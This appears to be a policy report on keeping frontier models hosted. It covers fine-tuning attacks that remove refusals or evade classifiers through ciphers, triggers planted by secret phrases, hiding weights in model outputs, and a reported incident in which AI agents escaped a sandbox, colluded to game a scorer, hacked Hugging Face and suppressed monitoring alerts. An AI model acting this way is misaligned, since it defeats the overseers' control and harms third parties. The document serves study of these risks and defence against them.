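One member of the group that used Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The group worked out where to find the model partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a supplier of training data. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

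The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, two weeks after the launch. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond one vendor's systems, according to The Next Web. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, reports that Anthropic said it had since revoked the access.

Vetted access failed on its first day for one of the most closely guarded models then in use. But nobody reported that the group had copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

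David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Small individual risks add up across that many people. If each of 3,000 people has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 100 people, it is about 10%. Lindner also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could breach the model, China must already have done so, but this was a guess.

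### Checking who the users are

Anthropic asks for a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address, according to Qian. Since September 2025, it has also refused companies if owners based in unsupported countries hold more than half the shares. In April 2026, it began asking some users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie, either for certain kinds of use or when their activity raises suspicion. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters often posed as these customers. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI warns it may suspend accounts used or resold from unsupported countries.

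Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reports that sellers have adapted by offering synthetic documents and the services of stand-in account holders. Qian heard that agents recruit stand-ins in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America. Criminals can reuse a stand-in's face and papers to open fraudulent bank accounts, and the stand-in may be blamed.

The checks also shut out people who may have done nothing wrong. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports that users complained in October 2026 that Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Since 12 November, eligibility has depended on a user's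 location and a company's ownership, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). A passport is poor evidence of either. Some users told EconoTimes that they lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs.

Honest users also lose privacy. They have to hand over a copy of their passport and an image of their face, and they can't change their face if that data is stolen.

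### Duties on intermediaries

Cloud companies are the easiest intermediaries to regulate because there are few of them and they already bill their customers. A law could require them to verify large customers, look for signs of copying or resale, and warn the developer. However, some promise not to show customers' requests to the developer, so the law would have to specify what they could share, perhaps account details and usage patterns but not the requests themselves.

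A similar duty on resellers would mainly bind the honest ones. Of the 17 unofficial resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 belonged to individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and four had already closed. Chinese rules technically forbid unregistered AI services, but Qian says that most transfer stations go unpunished and that the Chinese government currently has little interest in stopping its developers from using American models.

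### False alarms and shared warnings

Developers also look for suspicious patterns across accounts, but even an accurate detector will produce many false alarms if most customers are honest. Suppose resellers hold 1% of 10 million accounts, and the detector flags 90% of the resellers' accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 90,000 accounts correctly and 99,000 wrongly.

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against its bans in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. The number of mistaken bans may be higher because some people don't appeal. 袁 describes a user in mainland China who avoided detection for more than a year before Anthropic closed the account because its system had classified the user as under 18.

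In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) warned that many measures against copying would probably also flag legitimate activity and disrupt normal business. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, preferred measures, such as sharing intelligence between companies, that also help against other threats. Copiers often split their requests among several providers, so each provider sees only part of the pattern. Anthropic says that in some cases, partners who had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms helped it confirm who was responsible. It now shares technical warning signs with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities.

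If developers tell each other which customers they suspect of reselling, a business that one developer wrongly flags could lose access to several companies' models, and each company would need to hear about a successful appeal.

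## Does letting customers fine-tune a hosted model undo its safeguards?

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model can undo much of its training to refuse harmful requests without having access to the weights. Fine-tuning does not remove classifiers that the provider runs outside the model. At the end of 2026, the leading companies mostly limit fine-tuning to older or smaller models, so this weakness is more limited in practice than experiments suggest. A rule that only bans releasing the weights would not stop these companies from offering fine-tuning on newer or larger models.

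### How a fine-tuning API works

Each example a customer uploads is usually a prompt paired with the answer the customer wants. A law firm might upload 2,000 contracts with summaries in its house style. After training, the provider gives the customer a new model name to use in requests.

The training works as in distillation, except that the customer chooses the text to imitate. It makes this sum as small as possible:

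L = −Σ ln p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ)

θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the change to them. If the provider changed every weight, it would have to store a full copy of the model for each customer. It can instead train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that, as Google Cloud explains, the service combines with the original model. In a common design, two thin blocks of 4,096 × 8 numbers replace a full block of 4,096 × 4,096 changes. That is 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4%.

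In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies tasks and a grader instead of answers to imitate. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service pauses a job once it has cost $5,000.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable. Youstra and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* that GPT-4o reached a record score on a programming test after training on expert demonstrations. A customer's version may therefore be more capable than the one the developer tested before launch.

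### Why refusals weaken

The sum above counts only the customer's examples, so it doesn't reward the model for refusing to write malware. Training can therefore overwrite whatever the refusals depended on, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Most examples also show the model doing what it was asked, which may make it favour helpfulness over caution. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, suggest both explanations without settling which matters more.

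"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" (Qi et al., 2023) reports that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API on a very small set of harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made the model follow nearly any harmful instruction. After training on a somewhat larger set, the model gave answers with the most harmful rating to 91.8% of harmful test prompts, up from 1.8%. After training on an ordinary, harmless dataset, it did so for 31.8%. Malware and fraud were among the subjects where harmless training weakened refusals most.

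GPT-3.5 Turbo is now obsolete, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for its fine-tuned versions. But *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) confirmed that harmful fine-tuning of the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also got past OpenAI's checks. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, adds that harmless-looking data can sometimes do about as much damage as hostile data.

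Davies and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that a filter that judges training examples one at a time can miss harm that arises from their combination, though they did not think their own attack method was the most practical one for an attacker. Researchers have also found "emergent misalignment", in which training on flawed material in one narrow field makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. A provider therefore has to test a fine-tuned model well beyond the customer's own field.

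### Inside and outside the weights

How well a safeguard survives depends mainly on where it sits.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What the customer's training can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Weaken or remove them |
| The fine-tuned model checking itself | In the weights | Teach it to approve harmful requests |
| Probe that reads the model's internal activity | On the server | Change the activity, but not the probe |
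| Separate classifier | On the server | Change the text it sees, but not the classifier |
| Logs, rate limits and bans | On the server | Nothing |

A customer can evade a separate classifier by fine-tuning the model to converse in a code the classifier can't read. The fine-tuned model can read the code, but the provider can't trust it as a monitor because the customer trained it.

Youstra and colleagues tested probes as a way to detect harmful requests written in cipher. A probe is a simple formula that uses the numbers inside a model as it processes a request to estimate whether the request is harmful. The probes detected harmful requests with over 99% accuracy, including in kinds of cipher they had not been trained on. The same probe worked across several fine-tuned versions of the model, so a provider may not need to build a new one for every customer.

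The probes raised some false alarms on harmless requests, and the tests included only attacks that taught a model a code. Youstra and colleagues did not test the kind of attack Davies and colleagues describe. They also found that harmfulness shows up in many separate internal patterns, so a single probe could miss some of them.

If a provider's only safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests, one customer's fine-tuning job could remove most of its protection. A provider that uses classifiers like those around Claude Fable 5 would keep much more, as long as it also applied them to fine-tuned versions.

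### Screening the examples

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for the GPT-4 generation, describes an automatic check of the customer's data before training. If the check finds too much violence, sexual content, hate or self-harm, the training job fails. The check has no category for hacking or weapons, which matter most for frontier models.

Some screeners catch far more openly harmful fine-tuning data than others. Qi and colleagues ran three ordinary moderation tools on 100 plainly harmful answers, and the tools flagged between 17% and 27% of them. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100. But none of the four flagged a subtler dataset that also removed the model's refusals when used for fine-tuning.

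A provider can also add its own examples of refusals to the customer's data, so that fine-tuning trains the model to refuse as well. When Qi and colleagues added as many of these as there were harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. With the harmless dataset, adding 500 examples cut the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

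Repairing a model after fine-tuning has weakened its safeguards is difficult. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that the provider may not know which examples did the damage, or whether the customer will fine-tune the model again. It proposes that, before receiving any customer's data, the provider make the model's refusals harder to remove. *Antibody* (2026) also tries to weaken the influence of harmful examples during fine-tuning, which the provider can do because it controls the whole process. Both methods are research proposals.

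### Testing the result

Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the fine-tuned model and blocks its deployment if it produces too much harmful content. Customers cannot change the thresholds. OpenAI runs its own tests, which have also stopped honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that a model had failed after training on a dataset that had previously passed. OpenAI replied that it had rolled out an update to prevent this.

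A fixed set of test questions can miss behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Qi and colleagues produced a model whose answers received the highest harmfulness rating on 4.2% of ordinary test prompts, but on 63.3% when the prompts included a secret phrase.

Egler and colleagues tried a more flexible test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 the training data and access to both the original and the fine-tuned model, and asked it to investigate and give a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, it caught the harmful models in 56.2% of audits. A standard safety test alone caught them in 19.4%.

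The 1% false-alarm rate rests on a single audit out of 100 audits of harmless models. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the same auditor's detection rate fell to 6.2%. When one auditor instead reviewed the findings of ten others, the detection rate was 49.4%, also with no false alarms. Five harmless models are also too few to represent the variety of real customers, and some of the five had in fact become slightly less safe.

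An attacker who can try again is much more likely to succeed. Suppose each audit has a 56.2% chance of catching a harmful fine-tuning job, independently of the others, and the provider bans any account it catches. An attacker with one account then has a 43.8% chance of getting a harmful model through. With three accounts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.562³, or about 82%. Testing works much better if the provider also makes it hard to open a second account.

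### Who can fine-tune what

A provider can limit fine-tuning to customers it has vetted. It can then investigate a suspicious job before the customer uses the result, and it has fewer jobs to check. But vetting does little to stop a thief using an approved customer's API key, and it can't prevent harmless data from accidentally weakening the model's safeguards.

The other option is to withhold fine-tuning for the strongest models, as the large providers mostly do for now. Their published fine-tuning offers do not appear to include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

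OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. It turned away new organisations from 7 May 2026, and from 2 July it also turned away those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, which is 14 January for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a forum thread from May, a developer noted that customers could fine-tune only versions of GPT-4.1 and the small reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the closure, so the closure is not evidence that the company considered fine-tuning unsafe.

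Microsoft, by contrast, still lets customers fine-tune some of the OpenAI models it hosts on its own cloud. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026), a Microsoft employee, told existing customers that they could keep training those two models, but only on Microsoft's platform. In mid-2026, Microsoft also offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to customers generally and of GPT-5 by invitation. Customers can fine-tune several open-weight models on the platform too, but they could also download those models and train them without Microsoft's checks.

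Google is expanding its fine-tuning service. In its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google Cloud announced on 20 November 2026 that fine-tuning was generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It has also offered reinforcement fine-tuning of Gemini models as a preview. The November launch notes for the Gemini 4 models list their features in detail but do not mention fine-tuning.

However, Gemini 3.8 Flash is capable enough to be the default in CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing security flaws in software. Refusals matter in a model that capable, so keeping only the newest models off the list of those customers can fine-tune may not be enough.

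Anthropic offers the least access to fine-tuning. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. The other models it lists are Amazon's own and Meta's open-weight Llama models. Shankaran, founder of the software company CallSphere, writes that Anthropic's own API offers no fine-tuning.

### What the condition should say

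Qi and colleagues noted in 2023 that proposals for regulating frontier models tended to assume that nobody could modify a model after its developer had tested it. An API-only condition would repeat that mistake if it covered only the location of the weights. A provider could pass every test, keep the weights on its own servers and still serve a customer a fine-tuned version that no longer refuses anything.

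The simplest remedy is to forbid customers to fine-tune the models that the condition covers. A ban would affect few customers at present, because hardly anyone can fine-tune a frontier model. It would do more harm if hospitals or engineering firms came to need specialised versions of the strongest models, so the authority could allow exceptions for named customers and purposes.

If the authority permits fine-tuning more widely, the condition should treat each customer's version as part of the approved deployment. The provider would have to monitor every version with its own classifiers, which no customer has trained. It would also have to test each version for the dangers that led to the condition, such as help with hacking, and compare the results with the original model's. Because the best audit described above missed over 40% of harmful cases, the provider should still have to monitor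 versions in use after they pass.

Investigators would also need records. Microsoft's evaluation system keeps only its verdict on whether a model may be deployed, which protects customers' data but gives investigators little help in finding out what went wrong. The condition could require the provider to keep the training file for as long as the fine-tuned model is in use, and to restrict access to it as tightly as Anthropic restricts access to stored conversations.

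Someone also has to be responsible for what a fine-tuned model does. Qi and colleagues found it unclear who would be liable if a customer removed a model's safeguards, deliberately or by accident, and the model then caused harm. In a hosted service, it makes sense to hold the company that runs the training responsible, because it can inspect the data, refuse the job and switch off the resulting model. That company is not always the developer, so a condition that bound only OpenAI would not have covered the GPT-4o training that Microsoft continued to sell.

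## How well are the weights protected against theft?

Hosting a model gives its developer control only while nobody else has the weights. Leading developers probably protect their weights well enough to stop most ordinary criminals. No public evidence shows that any of them could stop a leading state that made the theft a priority. The most detailed study of the problem concluded in 2024 that security strong enough to stop such a state was not yet possible.

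### Where the copies are

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, lists five places where a developer may have to protect weights: the computers that train the model, the systems on which researchers test and alter it, the servers that run it for the developer's own staff, the servers that run it for customers, and the machines of another organisation that runs the model. For example, Microsoft hosts some OpenAI models on its own cloud, so the security of those weights depends partly on Microsoft's staff and software. Weights can also end up on employees' laptops unless the developer forbids it.

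Selling access at scale requires many copies of the weights. Suppose a group of chips holding one copy can generate 5,000 tokens a second, or 432 million a day. A service that generates a trillion tokens a day would need about 2,315 such groups, and more to handle busy hours.

The risk of theft does not rise in proportion to the number of identical servers behind the same defences. Adding a different kind of location, such as a second cloud company, may increase the risk more, because it brings in new software, staff and suppliers. RAND warns that one poorly guarded copy can be enough for a thief, however secure the others are. A developer can keep a spare copy on a machine with no network connection, but the copies that serve customers need a connection to receive requests and send answers.

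### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND interviewed about 30 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and compiled 38 attack methods in nine classes. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems of some kind.

| Class of attack | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker (a "zero-day") |
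| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Using a back door hidden in a login system |
| Going round the main defences | 3 | Finding another copy with weaker protection |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Working out weights from a model's answers |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that hardware gives off |
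| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with software that the developer installs |
| People | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

RAND includes distillation among the attacks specific to AI, although it produces an imitation of the model and leaves the thief without the file.

Strong protection against one class of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. The breach of the password company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the computer still ran the old version. Some attacks are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

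### RAND's five security levels

RAND grouped attackers into five categories by their skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) to match each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
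| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and the developer's own employees | Tightly restricted access to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Encrypted memory, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

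The independence of the layers matters as much as their number. If each layer misses one attack in ten and the misses are unrelated, an attacker gets through two layers one time in 100 and through four layers one time in 10,000. But if a single stolen administrator account opens all four, they protect the weights no better than one.

RAND offers the levels as a guide, not a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A law that required SL4 would therefore rest on a contested judgment about which measures work.

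### Limiting people and encrypting memory

RAND's experts saw insiders as a major risk. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer drastically cuts the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others considered this unnecessary or impractical. A developer can avoid much of this conflict by letting researchers use the weights without being able to copy them. A researcher submits an experiment through a restricted program, which runs it on the model and returns only the results.

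Two-person approval protects against a single corrupt employee. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would help a thief, and the system picks a random colleague to approve each request to copy the weights. A corrupt employee then has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting a corrupt approver. The protection is much weaker if approvers click "yes" without reading the request, or if a hacker has taken over both accounts.

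Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or on their way between machines, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Someone who controls the machine may then be able to copy them from its memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. A separate server releases the decryption key only after the chip proves that it is running approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read.

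Confidential computing would be especially useful on a partner's cloud, where the administrators work for another company. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it would be a major improvement, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. It does not help if the software approved to use the weights has a flaw that lets an attacker send them out.

### How long a theft takes

The size of frontier models helps their defenders. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes:

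2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 100 megabytes per second = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

A thief could finish overnight at the faster rate but would need three weeks at the slower one, giving the developer's staff time to notice. Compressing the file first would save time. Moonshot's compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro is a quarter of the full size, and at that ratio the 2 terabytes would take under six days to send at 1 megabyte a second. Sending pieces from 100 machines at once, each at 1 megabyte a second, would cut the time to 5.6 hours even without compression.

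Servers that only answer customers can work under a much lower limit, because text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, a group of chips that writes 5,000 tokens a second sends out only 20 kilobytes a second. Sending the 2-terabyte weight file at that rate would take more than three years. But all 2,315 groups together send about 46 megabytes a second, enough to send the file in 12 hours. The developer therefore needs a limit on each server and a way to notice when many servers behave oddly at the same time.

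RAND reports a heated debate among experts about bandwidth limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work. Both views may be right for different machines, because a server that sends only text needs little bandwidth, while researchers may have to move whole models between computers.

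Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting the rate at which data could leave the systems holding its weights. OpenAI described new restrictions on its research computers in August 2026, after its own agents broke into some of them. The company is limiting outgoing connections to approved destinations and adding tools that detect unusual volumes of data and attempts to smuggle it out.

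A thief who controlled a server could also hide the weights in ordinary answers. Wherever two words would fit equally well, the server could choose one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. At one bit per token, 2 terabytes of weights would take 16 trillion tokens, or 16 days of the entire service's output. If the thief's accounts received only 0.1% of that output, the theft would take about 44 years.

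The developer can check for data hidden in the model's responses by rerunning a sample of requests on a separate, trusted machine. With the same weights, settings and random numbers, that machine should produce almost exactly the same tokens as the original server, unless the server was hiding data in them. Chips differ slightly in how they round numbers, so the tokens will sometimes differ even when no data is hidden, and a patient thief could hide a little data among those differences.

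### Recovering weights from answers

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that customers could recover a small part of a hosted model's weights through its API, without breaking into anything. They exploited the model's final layer, which turns its internal state into a score for every possible next token:

z = W · h

Here h is the internal state, a list of d numbers, and W is the layer's table of weights. The result, z, is a list of perhaps 50,000 scores. Because every z is calculated from d numbers, the lists of scores can vary in only d independent directions. An attacker who collects more than d lists can count these directions to find d, then calculate W, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

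The APIs did not return complete lists of scores, but some returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues could work out the full list by raising the score of one token after another. They recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI stopped customers from combining the two features in the way the attack required.

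Even when the attack worked, it yielded far too few weights to run a model. GPT-3's final layer, with a width of 12,288 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, held roughly 0.35% of the model's 175 billion weights. The result is mainly a warning that a seemingly harmless API feature can expose some of the weights.

### Known leaks

In 2024, RAND counted one definite case, and arguably a second, in which someone had irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. The first was Meta's LLaMA. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. The second was a model from the French company Mistral. An employee of a customer with early access posted a compressed version in January 2024.

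In both cases, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders. API-only access would have removed that route to a leak, so these leaks support the case for hosting, whether or not the law treats a leak as a release. But they provide little evidence about how well hosted weights are protected against theft.

The small number of public cases is not very reassuring either. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

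Anthropic has had security failures that, as far as anyone has reported, did not expose any weights. After outsiders got access to Mythos in April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argued that the company's security did not appear good enough to protect dangerous capabilities. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff's work chat service, through flaws in other companies' software.

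Staff chats are unlikely to contain the weights, which take up several terabytes, but they may contain useful details of how the company trains its models. In a July 2026 follow-up to its earlier study, RAND concluded that such details are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and systems. A rival that stole these details would still have to train its own model, but it could avoid some expensive mistakes.

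### Could a developer stop a leading state?

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5, the highest of its security levels, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also said that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect any internet-connected system from a capable and determined state. The follow-up added that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels. That is a cautious guess about basic security, and it gives no reason to think that any of them has reached SL5.

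The companies have not promised to protect their weights against every attacker. The security standard Anthropic adopted for its strongest models in May 2025 excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's security levels to recommend how tightly to guard models with particular dangerous abilities. These recommendations are goals, and outsiders can't tell whether the company has met them.

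The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to name the attackers they intend to stop, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. This requirement is close to RAND's SL3, and a developer could arguably meet it without being able to stop a leading intelligence agency.

The value of API-only access to a regulator depends on which attackers the regulator is worried about. Keeping weights off the public internet denies them to criminals who could download a file but could not break into a well-defended data centre. It offers much less assurance against a rival state. But a state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so its theft would probably put the weights in far fewer hands than publishing them would.

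### When OpenAI's own agents broke out

RAND's categories describe human attackers. In July 2026, the attackers inside OpenAI's research systems were AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It had placed the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct access to the internet.

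The agents could still reach Artifactory, a service they used to install software. From 8 July, some of them exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet. They found login credentials exposed online and used them to break into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material related to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

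METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages through Artifactory, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. The attack seems mainly to have been an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

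The agents also attacked OpenAI. METR's investigation did not cover the most serious of these attacks, on 19 July, so the details come from OpenAI. One group used a recently published flaw in the Linux operating system to take full control of the machine running its sandbox, and could then move through connected systems. In a separate test, agents running on another internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access.

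The intruders gained control of a cluster of research computers and obtained access tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. They also created new connections that may have exposed part of the internal network to the internet. In November, OpenAI added that five agents had built on other agents' work to run commands on the research computers, change test settings and retrieve private grading code (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*).

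OpenAI's account of the attack on its own systems does not report that any weights were stolen, and the agents' level of access does not establish that they were. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the family of research models involved and locked down their weights. It later moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These are sensible precautions after any break-in.

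The clean-up suggests that keeping track of copies is hard. OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the model on 29 July, six days after it reported shutting down the whole family. RAND's SL2 already calls for a developer to monitor copies of weights across its network.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, and the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders discovered someone had taken over Artifactory with administrator privileges. They rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again within about a day.

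California sued OpenAI over the incident in November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". No court has yet decided whether that is true. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

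According to Boone, Bonta also cites a later disclosure by OpenAI that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This is a serious problem for protecting weights, because a limit on outgoing data gives staff time to respond only if the alerts still work. An agent with administrator access is in much the same position as a corrupt employee, except that it can work around the clock and share what it finds with hundreds of other agents.

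The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage by sending commands over the network while the models ran on computers OpenAI controlled. No one had to steal or publish a model. A hosted model that a customer connects to email, a browser or a company's software can likewise act far beyond the server that holds its weights.

Hosting a model lets its developer restrict agents, if the developer uses the controls it has. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the standing instructions and software it provides with its coding product could reduce attacks on outside systems to less than 1% of the level with its simpler research set-up. It had not applied those controls to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The research model behind most of the attack was never meant for customers, so a rule that took effect only at public deployment would not have covered it.

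## How would a law define the release of model weights?

A law that forbids releasing model weights has to specify which copies count as a release. A developer may put copies on a partner's cloud, in a customer's data centre and on a government computer without publishing the weights. Most existing laws avoid the problem by regulating a broader act, such as "deploying" a model, which covers both API access and downloads. A non-release mandate has to distinguish API access from downloads.

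### Eight cases

1. Public download: the developer posts the file for anyone, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.
2. Gated download: people apply and accept terms before they get the file, as researchers did for Meta's first LLaMA.
3. Customer's own servers: a bank runs a copy in its data centre under a contract that forbids sharing it.
4. Encrypted weights on a device: a phone or robot holds the file, and a protected chip decrypts it only to run the model.
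5. Partner cloud: another company runs the model for customers, as Microsoft does for OpenAI.
6. Government testers: an official laboratory receives a copy to examine.
7. Careless leak: an employee leaves the file on a server that anyone can reach.
8. Derivative: someone publishes a fine-tuned version of the model, or a student trained on its answers.

The number of people who hold a model's weights is a poor measure of how much control the developer has lost. A developer could put encrypted weights on a million phones without any of the owners being able to copy them, but could lose control of an unencrypted file held by a single bank if one employee posted it online. A Mistral model leaked in roughly this way in January 2024.

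### Wordings that governments have tried

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required the Commerce Department to study powerful models with "widely available" weights. It gave posting on the internet as an example but did not define the phrase. When the department asked for public comments, it suggested 10,000 or 1 million recipients as possible cut-offs. A number is easy to apply, but with a cut-off of 10,000, a developer could give the weights to 9,999 companies without making them "widely available". The order did not restrict publication, but it required developers of the largest models to report who held the weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

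The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 required a licence to send the closed weights of the largest models to most of the world, but it exempted published weights. American export regulations treat information as published when the public can get it and share it without restriction, and they mostly do not control such information. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one Indian company but not to post them for everyone. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model.

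These exemptions suit a rule meant to keep secrets from rivals, because a published file is no longer secret, but they would undermine a containment rule, because a developer could escape control by publishing. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights after developers have lost control of them, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

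The general export regulations, which remain in force, already use the word "release", and showing controlled technology to one foreign employee can count as releasing it. Under certain conditions, sending a securely encrypted file abroad is not an export, though handing over the key can be. This distinction would help with encrypted weights, but a device that holds both the file and the means to decrypt it doesn't fit clearly into either category. Export powers can also apply to a model when no weights are transferred, as they did in the June 2026 order against Fable 5.

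The European Union's AI Act regulates "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Its introductory text names APIs, downloads and physical copies as ways of doing this, so the term does not separate hosting from publishing. However, the Act excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork if the weights are public and the licence lets people use, change and share the model. European Commission guidance excludes licences that forbid commercial use or add restrictions once a product has many users. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category.

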